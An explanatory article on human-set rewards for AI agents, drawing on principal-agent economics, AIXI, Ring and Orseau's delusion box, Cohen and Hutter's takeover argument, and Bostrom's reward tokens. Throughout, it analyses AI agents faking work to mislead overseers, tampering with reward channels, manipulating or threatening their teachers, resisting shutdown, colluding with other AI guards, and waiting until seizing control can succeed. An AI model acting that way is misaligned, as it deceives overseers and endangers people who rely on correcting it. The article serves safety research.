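# Human-controlled reward for advanced AI agents and the problem of unobservable actions

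## Rewards set by a person, and actions the person cannot see

In human-controlled reward, a person judges an artificial agent's work and sets a number, the reward, that the agent learns to increase. This is appealing because nobody has to define good work in advance, as long as someone can recognise it afterwards. The method appears in theoretical models of ideal agents, in proposals to give an advanced AI a reward button, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chat assistants on people's judgments of their answers. In each case the person sees only part of what the agent does and bases the reward on that part. Since the 1970s, economists have studied a closely related problem, in which employers cannot watch their staff and insurers cannot watch their customers drive.

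### A bookkeeper with a dial

Suppose a small firm hands its bookkeeping to an AI agent. Each month the agent receives invoices, receipts and bank statements, posts the entries and delivers a balance sheet. The owner reads it, perhaps checks a few lines, and sets the agent's reward by turning a dial to a point between 0 and 1. Any channel through which a person sets an agent's reward is a *reward dial*, whether it is a slider, a button, a star rating or a choice between two drafts. The person who sets it is the *overseer*.

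The vocabulary for describing such an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from reward. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) gives a compact version. The agent and its *environment* (everything outside the agent, including the owner) take turns. The environment sends an *observation*, here the month's documents, and a *reward* between 0 and 1. The agent then takes an *action*, such as posting an entry or emailing a supplier. These turns form a history, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on. The agent's *policy*, written π, assigns a probability to each possible next action based on the history so far. A good policy collects a lot of reward over time. How much later months count is a separate choice, usually made by multiplying the reward in month i by γⁱ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient, while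 one with γ close to 0 gives little weight to anything beyond the next reward.

In this mathematics, the reward is a number that arrives with the documents, and nothing ties it to how well the books are kept. Legg and Hutter noted that if the agent had complete control over its rewards, the framework would become meaningless, because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward forever. They thought the most accurate picture would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but they folded it into the environment for convenience. In the bookkeeping case, the goal system is the owner with the dial, and the owner and the dial are both part of the world the agent acts on.

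The *true reward* is what the month's work is worth to the owner. The *observed reward* is the dial's final setting, and the agent receives only this reward.

### How the two numbers come apart

Suppose the invoices and the bank statement disagree by $400. The agent can look for the missing invoice, or it can post $400 to "miscellaneous expenses" and deliver a sheet that balances. The owner sees a balanced sheet either way. The second option is *misleading the overseer*. The owner still controls the reward and sets it freely and sincerely, but bases it on a false appearance. *FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark for AI bookkeeping, includes records whose source documents contain planted contradictions. The correct response is to flag the inconsistency and leave the entries and the balance sheet empty. The benchmark's designers can score that response properly because they planted the contradiction.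 An ordinary owner comparing a blank sheet with a tidy one might well reward the fabrication.

The agent could also interfere with the dial instead of the books, which is called *reward tampering*. It might overwrite the stored score, lock the owner out of the slider, or pressure the owner until they can no longer judge freely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes both kinds of behaviour in an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no messes. The robot might cover a mess with something it cannot see through, disable its own vision, or hide from people so that they cannot tell it about new messes. The paper calls all of this *reward hacking*, but it is useful to separate the cases because they need different remedies. Checking the ledger more closely helps against a faked balance sheet but does little about an agent that writes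 its own score, and the reverse is true of a tamper-proof dial.

Another failure can occur without the agent ever intending to mislead the owner. If honest books show an unexpected loss, or a correct write-off that looks like a blunder, the owner may turn the dial down. An agent that learns from the dial will then make fewer write-offs, and after enough months its books will match what the owner finds plausible.

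### Hidden action

The underlying problem is the *unobservable action*, which is something the agent does that the overseer cannot see or cannot tell apart from something else. When a *principal* delegates work to an *agent*, economists call such behaviour *hidden action* and the resulting problem *moral hazard*. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that when the principal cannot observe effort directly, it is rational for the agent to cut corners.

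The standard analysis is *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), by the economist Bengt Holmström. The agent privately chooses an action a, which can be thought of as effort and which, together with chance, determines a payoff x. The principal sees x but not a, and pays the agent s(x). If the principal could see the effort, a simple contract that penalised the agent for anything but the right action would be enough. Otherwise, pay has to depend on results, which depend partly on luck. The agent in the model dislikes risk, so it values pay that varies with luck less than fixed pay with the same average. The best available contract is therefore strictly worse than the one the parties could have signed if effort were observable.

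Now let the principal also see a second signal y, perhaps a supervisor's impression or an audit. Is it worth using? Holmström's answer is that y has value if and only if it carries information about effort beyond what x already carries. In symbols, y is worthless exactly when the joint probability of the two signals splits as

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a),

so that effort appears only in the factor without y. If no such split exists, some contract using y makes both parties better off, however noisy y may be, provided it costs nothing to obtain and use. One of his examples is a repairman whose care affects how long a machine runs, although the machine may also fail because of a component he does not control. Once the principal can tell which part failed, the contract can pay him more when the fault was not his. A record of delays at the bank would protect an honest bookkeeping agent in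 the same way.

According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a later paper, economists regard the result as the most robust finding in the moral hazard literature, and it has influenced work on executive pay, insurance and regulation. The theorem does not show how much a signal is worth. An audit is worth buying only if the improvement it brings exceeds its cost, and that improvement can never exceed the value of seeing the action itself. Holmström mentions two ways to reduce the cost: investigating only when the outcome is bad, or checking at random. The first suits repairmen but would miss faked books, because books are faked to make the outcome look good. In a footnote about the second, he adds that an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough if the check reveals the action precisely and the penalties can be high, but both conditions are doubtful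 for an AI overseer.

Harris and Raviv (1979) found that the principal gains nothing from monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk, and an AI agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent to risk in its reward. The principal can instead, in effect, sell such an agent the project. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the agent pays a lump sum, keeps all the returns, and then has every reason to choose the most productive action. This solution requires somebody who can give the agent the true returns, and a person who sets the reward by how the books look cannot do that.

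### Measured and unmeasured work

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, described his career as a move away from models narrowly focused on pay for performance, towards models of employees with several tasks at once. The turning point for present purposes is Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their leading case is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well and curiosity or creative thinking hardly at all, so the bonus raises effort on basic skills partly by drawing it away from the rest. (They also cite a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her students, which is misleading the overseer in its plainest form.)

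In their model, the best bonus on test scores depends on how the two kinds of work compete. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. Let C₁₂ be the amount by which effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ the rate at which the marginal cost of effort on thinking skills rises with that effort. The best bonus is then proportional to B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. When the two tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink. It can fall to zero or below even though basic skills are valuable and the test is perfectly accurate.

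Holmström and Milgrom prove a sharper version for a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of what the owner can't measure. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor attend only to punctuality, so the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, and that within that amount they are willing to follow the owner's wishes. An agent that cares only about the dial has no such willingness, so if its dial is fixed at 0.5, it has no reason to keep books at all. A fixed reward can work for an agent only to the extent that training has given it some aim besides reward.

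Another of their suggestions applies better to AI agents. A principal can encourage a task by rewarding it or by restricting the activities that compete with it, and restrictions are useful when performance is hard to assess. For instance, the owner might bar the agent from posting anything to "miscellaneous expenses" without attaching a document.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. An agent divides limited effort among the many qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The principal gives each quality i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each covered quality a weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as though a covered quality had weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an uncovered one only (1 − λ)wᵢ, where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. They prove that for any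 λ above zero, the agent puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than the principal would want.

The proof shows that the distortion exists, but not how large it is. Suppose two qualities are equally important, only one is checked (with r = w), and each grows with the square root of the effort put into it. At λ = 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the checked quality, but the total value of its work falls by only about 5%. At λ = 0.8, it puts 96% of its effort there, and the value falls by about 17%. Wang and Huang also argue that adding tools makes the problem worse, because each interacting pair of tools adds something new to check. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Coverage then shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation keeps pace with the number of pairs.

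### Where the agent is unlike an employee

An employee has their own interests, and the employer uses pay to bring them closer to its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI agent seems to be in a different position, since its designer sets its goal and the two should, in principle, share it. In Wang and Huang's notation, training could in principle reduce λ to zero and eliminate the distortion, which no employer can do. But the designer has to set the goal through an incomplete reward, and once the agent has learned from that reward, any gap between it and what people value becomes a conflict of interest much like the one in the economic models. The conflict can also involve goals the designer never specified. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes trained models that gather information relevant to their task while pursuing goals,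 such as self-preservation, that nobody explicitly instilled.

Employees also do much that their contracts don't mention. A person paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that is in the way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the law, reputation and guilt that surround every human agreement. None of these constrain a robot rewarded only for moving boxes. Threats and bonuses can also fail. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem. For example, telling a bookkeeping model that it will lose its year-end bonus has no effect unless something in its training or design makes it act on such losses.

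In Holmström's model, the principal knows which actions the agent can take and agrees with the agent about the odds. An agent more capable than its overseer may fake accounts in a way the overseer has never imagined, or may tamper with the control that sets its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "strongly strategic" if it can rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people, and they regard what economics can offer for such systems as speculative. Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that beyond some threshold of capability agents move from gaming an evaluation to degrading it, which amounts to a shift from misleading the overseer to tampering.

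### How much inspection would be enough?

The following calculation combines these ideas, using invented numbers for illustration. The owner sets the dial to 1 when the month's books look successful and to 0 when they do not. Honest work looks successful 70% of the time, because some months really are a mess. Faked work looks successful 95% of the time. The owner inspects with probability q, and an inspection exposes faking with probability d. If the faking is exposed, the agent loses the month's reward and receives a further penalty P.

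Honest work then earns 0.70 on average. Faking earns

0.95(1 − qd) − qdP,

and honesty pays better only if

qd > 0.25 / (0.95 + P).

With P = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.13. If an inspection catches a fake half the time, the owner would need to inspect about one month in four, which is tolerable. With no penalty beyond the lost month, the right-hand side is about 0.26, and the owner would have to inspect more than half the months.

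Now suppose the agent is much better at faking than the owner is at checking, so that d = 0.01. Even if the owner inspects every month, P must exceed about 24. A dial that runs from 0 to 1 cannot impose a penalty that large, because its lowest setting is zero, which the agent already receives when it is caught. Scaling up the whole dial doesn't help, because the gain from faking grows in proportion. The owner could hold the dial at zero in later months, but each month would take only 0.70 from the agent, so the punishment would have to last almost three years. Even then, it would deter only an agent that gives those later months full weight.

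A dial that could go down to −24 would be subject to the failure that needs no bad intent. Suppose inspections also condemn honest books by mistake one time in 200, half as often as they catch fakes. Honest work then risks the penalty too, so the P required roughly doubles, to about 49. If inspections condemn honest and faked books equally often, no penalty is large enough, because the verdict does not depend on what the agent did and is therefore a worthless signal in Holmström's sense. Penalties also fail when d = 0 and inspectors never mistake honest books for fakes, because faking earns 0.95 and honest work earns 0.70 no matter how often the owner looks or how severe the threat is.

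## AIXI with a person supplying the reward

No penalty deters the bookkeeping agent once its fakes are good enough. Theorists usually study what a far more capable agent would do with a human-controlled reward by starting from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. Nobody can run AIXI on a real computer, but it is fully defined by a single formula that selects every action solely to maximize expected total reward.

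### How AIXI chooses

AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing its observations and rewards. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares it to an idealised chess computer that plays perfectly because it works through every combination of moves. AIXI considers every sequence of actions, for every way the universe might be.

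Simpler universes count for more. Let q be a program that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards, let ℓ(q) be its length in bits, and let U be the idealised general-purpose computer (a universal Turing machine) that runs it. AIXI gives q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. A whole history then has the combined weight of all the programs that would produce it:

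W(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing an action in round k of a life that lasts m rounds. With W as shorthand for the weight, and with braces showing what each maximum or sum ranges over, it is

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ).

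This is easiest to read from the last round backwards. For each history that could still happen, AIXI adds up the remaining rewards and multiplies the total by that history's weight. At each of the environment's moves, it sums over what the environment might send. At each of its own moves, it picks the action with the highest total, assuming it will keep choosing well afterwards. It then takes the first action of the best plan.

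AIXI learns by discarding hypotheses, which are programs, when their output disagrees with what has happened. As long as two programs both match everything so far, the ratio of their weights stays the same. If one is ten bits longer than the other, it has 1/1,024 of the other's weight after the first round and after the millionth.

Simplified approximations of AIXI can be run. Hutter describes one that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. The program running each game awards the points, and problems arise when a person awards them instead.

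### A person at the reward input

Hutter (2003) wrote in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the agent learns from its environment but the environment need not learn from the agent, because humans will eventually be that environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". As in the framework of Legg and Hutter, though, the person is part of the environment, and the programs q only predict what reward will arrive. If a certain email to the bookkeeping firm's owner is followed by a higher setting on the dial, the sum is the same whether the email contained an accurate balance sheet or a threat.

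Hutter saw this too, writing in his 2005 book on AIXI (pp. 238–239) that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He regarded this as a general problem that any successful AI would cause, rather than a fault of AIXI, since any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us. He was less worried about direct tampering. He thought AIXI might hack into its own reward feedback where there were no people to manipulate, but would probably resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term effects. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) gives the same answers, that AIXI would likely not hack its reward system, because it would end up dead and so receive little long-term reward, but would likely manipulate or threaten its teachers for more reward.

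The argument relies heavily on the comparison with drugs, which is doubtful. Heroin harms the user's judgment and health as well as giving pleasure, but overwriting a stored score does not harm a computer program in either way. The agent's long-term reward would be small only if tampering led to its destruction, for instance because someone noticed and switched it off, and an agent that plans ahead can take steps to prevent that.

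Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011) argued, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises it, that a reinforcement learner may alter its environment to increase its rewards whether or not this achieves any human goal. The people supplying the reward are part of that environment. They get tired, change their minds and make mistakes, so an agent that can replace them with a more reliable source of reward has a reason to do so. Dewey proposed an agent that uses its observations to judge how well the world is going by a utility function, instead of maximising a number it receives. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reports that a reward maximiser will work against each attempt to stop it from taking over its reward, and that switching to Dewey's design removes the problem. With that design, someone must still supply the utility function, which the reward button was meant to make unnecessary.

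### The delusion box

In the same year, Ring and Orseau added tampering to the model in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They divided the environment into an inner world and a *delusion box*. Everything the inner world sends the agent, including reward, passes through the box first. Each action has two parts, one that affects the inner world and one that programs the box to change what the agent receives. At the start, the box changes nothing. Ring and Orseau meant it to represent any short-circuit an agent might find in practice, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out its reward. They also assumed, for simplicity, that nothing in the inner world can read the box's program, which makes programming the box an unobservable action in the strictest sense.

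A reward learner can set the box to report a reward of 1 in every round. Will it? Let P be the probability it assigns to there being a box at all, and r̄ the average reward it would earn without using one. Using the box is worth at least P per round. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), because even in a world with no box the reward cannot exceed 1. The agent must therefore be using the box by the time

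P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The threshold is about 0.77 for an honest bookkeeper whose reward averages 0.7, and about 0.95 for one whose reward averages 0.95. Higher reward for honest work makes the agent wait for better evidence, but it never removes the threshold unless the reward is already perfect. The bound also favors the designers, because it assumes that in a world without a box, honest work would earn the maximum and trying to use a box would earn nothing. If a failed attempt loses little reward, the agent will try much sooner.

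Ring and Orseau considered three other kinds of agent. One that seeks a goal defined by its observations uses the box to show itself the observations that count as success. One that seeks to predict its inputs uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone in the long run, because it learns nothing from signals it has written itself. The weakness therefore extends beyond reward buttons to other goals that an agent can meet by changing its own inputs.

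Ring and Orseau's second model addresses Hutter's expectation that the risk of being shut down would make the agent leave its reward alone. They put the agent's own code inside the environment, where other things can rewrite it. In the special case they studied, the agent may be replaced by a "simpleton" that always sets the box to report zero. The reward is 1 while the original code survives and 0 once the simpleton takes over. Maximising reward therefore requires preserving the code, and the best possible reward learner behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive. The agent changes only the reward part of its input, so it still sees the rest of the world and can watch for danger. In this setting, the risk of being shut down gives the agent a reason to prevent the shutdown. Hutter did refer readers to Ring and Orseau right beside his "likely no".

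These results are narrower than they may sound. Ring and Orseau called most of them "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems, and the survival result holds for an agent that already knows its environment. *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser-based set of simulations, includes a grid with one tile that lets the agent replace every reward with the largest number the software can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The simulation shows which action maximises reward when the means of tampering are one step away, but it provides little evidence of how readily an agent would find such means in an office.

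AIXI's formula places the agent outside the world it acts on, which makes it an awkward model of a machine that somebody can unplug. An argument about what an agent would do to avoid being switched off therefore needs premises that the formula does not supply. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state precisely the failures commonly alleged to result from this separation and to prove that they occur, focusing on a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the history to be predicted.

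### Did Hutter agree?

The reference entry *Delusion Box* records that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued earlier than Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In 2012 he claimed that Hutter had come to realise, after discussion with staff at Yudkowsky's institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button.

Hutter denied ever saying so and called these "mainly open questions". A colleague of Yudkowsky's remembered overhearing a conversation that seemed to fit the story, but it was with Jürgen Schmidhuber rather than Hutter. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have misremembered, though he also suspected that Hutter had been convinced and had later talked himself out of it. Nobody produced a record to settle the matter.

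Hutter's book and his 2012 papers say that AIXI would probably leave its reward system alone. But *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he published with Michael Cohen and Badri Vellambi in 2020, says that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks because of its "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", and cites Ring and Orseau for this claim. Two years later he co-authored the most developed argument that an advanced reward learner would take control of its reward by force.

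### Two explanations of the same rewards

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from what an agent can learn about where its reward comes from. Cohen and Hutter retold the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, with an example that rules out human error. In the example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

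At least two explanations fit everything the agent has experienced: reward equals the number on the box, or reward equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the *distal* and the *proximal* model, because the camera is closer than the box to the computer that runs the agent. Other models also fit, such as one in which reward equals the number sent down the wire after the software has read it. In normal operation, all these models predict the same rewards, so ordinary experience doesn't favour one over another. AIXI therefore keeps all the corresponding programs, at their initial relative weights.

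The agent can distinguish the two models by slipping a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It will receive the number on the paper, so the distal model will be false. No other result is possible, since the agent only receives what reaches its sensor. Cohen and colleagues therefore say that such an agent can never tell the message apart from what the message refers to. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the people, and "no observation can refute that".

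In the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, one of the hosts asked whether designers could rule out the wrong model in training by occasionally covering the display themselves and pressing a button that tells the agent to disregard those rewards. Cohen answered that a slightly longer proximal model would still fit the training data, one in which reward equals what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. He left open whether designers could add enough exceptions to make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to give it much weight, and said he would like to see people study this.

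When a person sets the reward with a dial, the reward might track the quality of the books, the owner's opinion of the books, or the position of the dial. The owner's ordinary misjudgments are enough to distinguish the first two, so an agent can learn to mislead the owner without running any experiment. To distinguish the owner's opinion from the dial's position, the agent needs a case where the two don't match. It could create one itself, but if the owner's finger slipped on the dial, the agent could learn which one the reward tracks without intervening.

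### The six assumptions

In the podcast, Cohen lists the assumptions that lead from this ambiguity to disaster. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do. He gives the example of an agent that gets fifty tries at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must guess early in each game what earns points, test the guess and use the answer. An agent that has only learned habits for one narrow task need not do this, but Cohen expects much economically valuable work to require it.

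Next, he assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. He thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce agents that plan this way unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it, though he has designed an agent for which the assumption fails.

The third assumption is that the agent does not consider the distal model vastly more plausible from the start, and the fourth is that testing the two models costs little. An example with invented numbers shows how they work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 a round, control of the signal would earn 1, and a test costs one round's reward. If the proximal model has probability p and N rounds remain, testing pays when

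0.3 · p · N > 0.7.

If the proximal model is ten bits longer than the distal one, p is about 1/1,025 and the test pays once about 2,400 rounds remain. If it is a hundred bits longer, the agent would need some 3 × 10³⁰ rounds. An agent that counts only the next five rounds would need p to be at least 0.47 before it bothered. (The sum also takes for granted that the agent could make use of what it learned.)

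Cohen gives chess as a case where the third assumption fails. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler theory than one about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess and evaluates the final position, so a chess program would have no reason to consider the second theory. But an agent that must understand cameras, computers and offices to do its job already has most of the more complex description in its world model, and adding that reward comes through the camera takes only a few more bits.

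The number of bits depends on the language in which the hypotheses are written, and the argument gives no way to choose that language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky or malicious choice of the universal machine U, which defines this language, can make AIXI misbehave drastically. When the task is only to predict, the choice matters less as data accumulate and rule out bad hypotheses. Here the initial bias remains, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions and no data can separate them. The bias could also help the designers, since a machine or training process that made the distal model much shorter would break the argument at this step. Nobody has shown how to do this for a general-purpose agent, or how to check that it has been done.

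The fifth assumption is that if the agent has enough kinds of action available, some course of action would let it take control away from people, and a sufficiently advanced agent would find it. The sixth and last is that such an agent can probably beat a weaker player in any winnable game. Cohen finds the sixth fairly obvious. He thinks designers could make the fifth false by sealing the agent in a room with its overseer and having it count only reward received before the door opens. He also says an agent with a short enough horizon should not behave as the argument predicts.

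The argument therefore depends mostly on the third and fifth assumptions, together with a long horizon. The other assumptions mainly describe competence, and anyone who expects very capable agents will find them hard to reject. This also means that the argument covers only agents that plan far ahead for reward, understand the machinery delivering it, and can reach that machinery and the people around it. Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments might ban agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include people.

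### Why take over the world to press a button?

The hosts objected most sharply to the step from tampering to takeover. One of them said it should be much easier for a clever program to edit a line of its own code than to conquer the planet, and asked why it wouldn't just do that and stop. Cohen replied that if the agent sets a memory cell to its maximum and people notice, they will shut it down the next day and the reward will end. For an agent that counts reward over a long future, that is a bad plan under any model of the world, so the agent must also make sure that no one can reverse the change.

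This leads to a competition for resources. An agent that already expects maximum reward with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶ can still gain by raising the probability to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Defences against comets, cosmic rays and interfering humans all use energy, and nothing in the agent's objective limits how much it uses. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent building a fortress around its camera and leaving people no energy to grow food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent rewarded for smiles that glues a photograph of a smiling face to its camera, and may then eliminate any human who could take the photograph away.

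The other host asked whether the difference between the two models mattered if the danger comes from the agent's fear of interference, since an agent that believed the distal model might also seize power to protect what it was maximising. Cohen said it might, but that with the magic box this would be harmless by definition, because the agent would be securing a good world. If a person were typing in how satisfied they are, he said, an agent that cared about their satisfaction would have a reason to hold back, because the person would probably not be satisfied with a takeover. This reply is only partly reassuring. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* considers an agent that tries to increase the value people place on their world, and notes that it could succeed by altering the people.

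Using other AI systems as guards does not obviously help. If several agents, each somewhat more capable than a human, watch over a still more capable one, and they too seek reward over a long future, the strongest agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them. Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. A host objected that large and capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that doing so is hard. He resisted setting two agents against each other, because the balance would last only until one gained an advantage, for example by winning the trust of the people both were trying to influence.

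The hosts also raised the objection that training on reward need not produce a system that pursues reward. That is partly a question about how trained models behave, which experiments can address.

### An agent with nothing to hide until the end

In Holmström's model, the employer is harmed because the agent shirks unobserved. The argument of Cohen and colleagues holds even if the employer can see everything the agent does. The bookkeeping agent can post every entry correctly for ten years, in full view, because honest work is the best way to earn reward until something better is available. An auditor who checked every line would have no errors to find.

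Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.7 a month from honest work for as long as it operates. An attempt to seize the dial succeeds with probability s and then brings 1 a month. If it fails, the owner shuts the agent down and it gets nothing more. The attempt has the higher expected reward only when s exceeds 0.7, or 0.99 if honest work brings 0.99. The owner can therefore delay an attempt by giving more reward for honest work, but s may rise past any level the owner can match as the agent becomes more capable or gets access to more systems. Past behaviour gives no warning of this, since an agent with s at 0.6 and one with s at 0.1 have the same record of honest work.

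*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about timing. It compares a trained AI to a grizzly bear that has been doing tricks for fish and one day understands where the fish come from. The AI would avoid tampering with its reward while its operators could still notice and respond. It would first try to gain enough control to tamper safely.

Cohen doubted that less advanced agents would cause smaller versions of the disaster, because people switch off an agent that does anything that looks bad, so small-scale tampering would be a poor way to earn reward. This reasoning applies to an agent that accurately estimates its chances of success. An agent that overestimates them will try too early and get caught, and such failures may be the best warning an overseer gets. Reviewing past work does not protect against an agent that avoids this mistake, so the overseer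 has to see the attempt as it begins, while there is still time to stop it.

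## Offering reward as payment: tokens, buttons and user ratings

Several writers accept that an advanced agent may want reward, or something close to it, and ask whether people could use it as payment. A person would control the supply and hand it out in return for work. An agent that works honestly only until it can seize its reward resembles an employee who stays until a better offer comes along, and employers keep such employees longer by paying them more. The arrangement works only if honest work is worth more to the agent than rebellion and the person can tell what work they are rewarding.

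### Secret keys

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed such a scheme in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes in *Reward button alignment*. Bostrom began with an AI whose final goal is that nobody ever presses a certain red button in a bunker. The button need not do anything, so a lump of Play-Doh would work. The AI only has to believe that the button is more likely to stay unpressed if it serves its principal than if it rebels.

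He then replaced the button with "cryptographic reward tokens". Before building the AI, its designers generate a series of secret numbers, each the key to a cipher, and build the ciphers into the AI's motivation so that it values receiving the keys. The AI can check a key but cannot work one out, so using Ring and Orseau's delusion box to write its own inputs would not give it a real key. The operators store the keys where they can quickly destroy them, and hand them out at a steady rate while the AI cooperates.

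Bostrom also capped the total the AI can gain. Each token gives the AI 99% of what remains below the cap. With a cap of 1, the first token gives 0.99 and the second gives 0.0099. Bostrom wrote that the AI would always cooperate if it believed that rebelling carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and that cooperating carried less than a 1% risk.

Let R be the value still left. A cooperating AI gets the next token with a probability above 0.99, so cooperating is worth more than

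0.99 × 0.99R = 0.9801R,

even if no later token ever comes. A rebelling AI gets the next token with a probability of at most 0.98. If success brings all the later tokens as well, and failure ends the supply, rebelling is worth at most 0.98R.

Bostrom is therefore right that cooperating is worth more, but only by one ten-thousandth of R. This comparison slightly undervalues cooperation, because a cooperating AI can expect later tokens too. If each of them carries the same 1% risk, and one loss ends the supply, cooperating is worth about 0.9899R. The margin is then about 0.01R, which roughly matches the difference between the two risks. Whether the AI cooperates depends on how it estimates these two small risks. If it thinks there is a 3% chance that the operators will fail to deliver each token, cooperating is worth only about 0.97R, and a rebellion with a 2% risk is the better bet.

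The steep steps help deter rebellion. Suppose the AI could instead earn 100 tokens of equal value, each with a 1% risk of ending the supply. Honest work would bring it about 63 tokens on average and a successful takeover all 100, so it would rebel if the takeover's risk of failure were below about 37%. With Bostrom's steps, it rebels only if that risk is below about 1%. But the steps also mean that the remaining tokens soon have little value compared with anything else the AI wants. After three tokens, only a millionth of the original value remains. That makes no difference to an AI that wants only tokens, because the proportions are the same at every stage, but an AI with even a slight interest in something else would by then care almost only about that.

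Bostrom objected that the AI might reasonably fear the operator would change his mind, raise the standard, fail to notice that it had done its part, or become incapacitated. Together these risks could exceed the risk of seizing the keys, which for an unconfined AI "may be like taking candy from a baby". He also pointed out that the scheme assumes people can tell whether the AI's results serve their interests. If an owner gives the AI a token for a faked balance sheet, it will fake more of them.

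Byrnes adds that researchers now rarely talk about giving an AI a final goal, because they have to train it and see what it comes to want. He thinks the tokens could still be used, perhaps with a key that several people must agree to release, but that they are only marginally better than a button on a wall.

### A button on the wall

Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents, calls the reward button "a terrible plan" but examines it in detail because he expects people to try it.

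He imagines a future agent that learns somewhat as he thinks the human brain does. Its *reward function* is code that issues reward. Its *value function* is a learned estimate of how good a plan is, which the agent checks before acting. When reward arrives, learning raises the value of whatever came just before it. AIXI, by contrast, evaluates every plan directly by the reward it predicts the plan will bring.

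This kind of learning easily links reward to a button press that the agent can see, because the press always comes immediately before the reward. Byrnes would first let the agent learn about the world, for instance from videos. The programmers would then turn down its other sources of reward, such as curiosity, and press the button a few times while it watches. Telling the agent about the button would not be enough, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing about them. But he thinks a few presses would be enough, because a person can start making competent plans to return to a restaurant after one delicious meal there. The operator would also have to keep every promise to press the button, so that the agent believes later offers.

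The agent would then want the button to be pressed, and would do other things to make that happen. Byrnes distinguishes this from wanting reward itself, much as wanting to eat when hungry differs from wanting the brain's response to food. The agent might have no interest in the wire behind the button, but if it ever shorted the wire, it would receive reward, its value function would change, and it would want to short it again.

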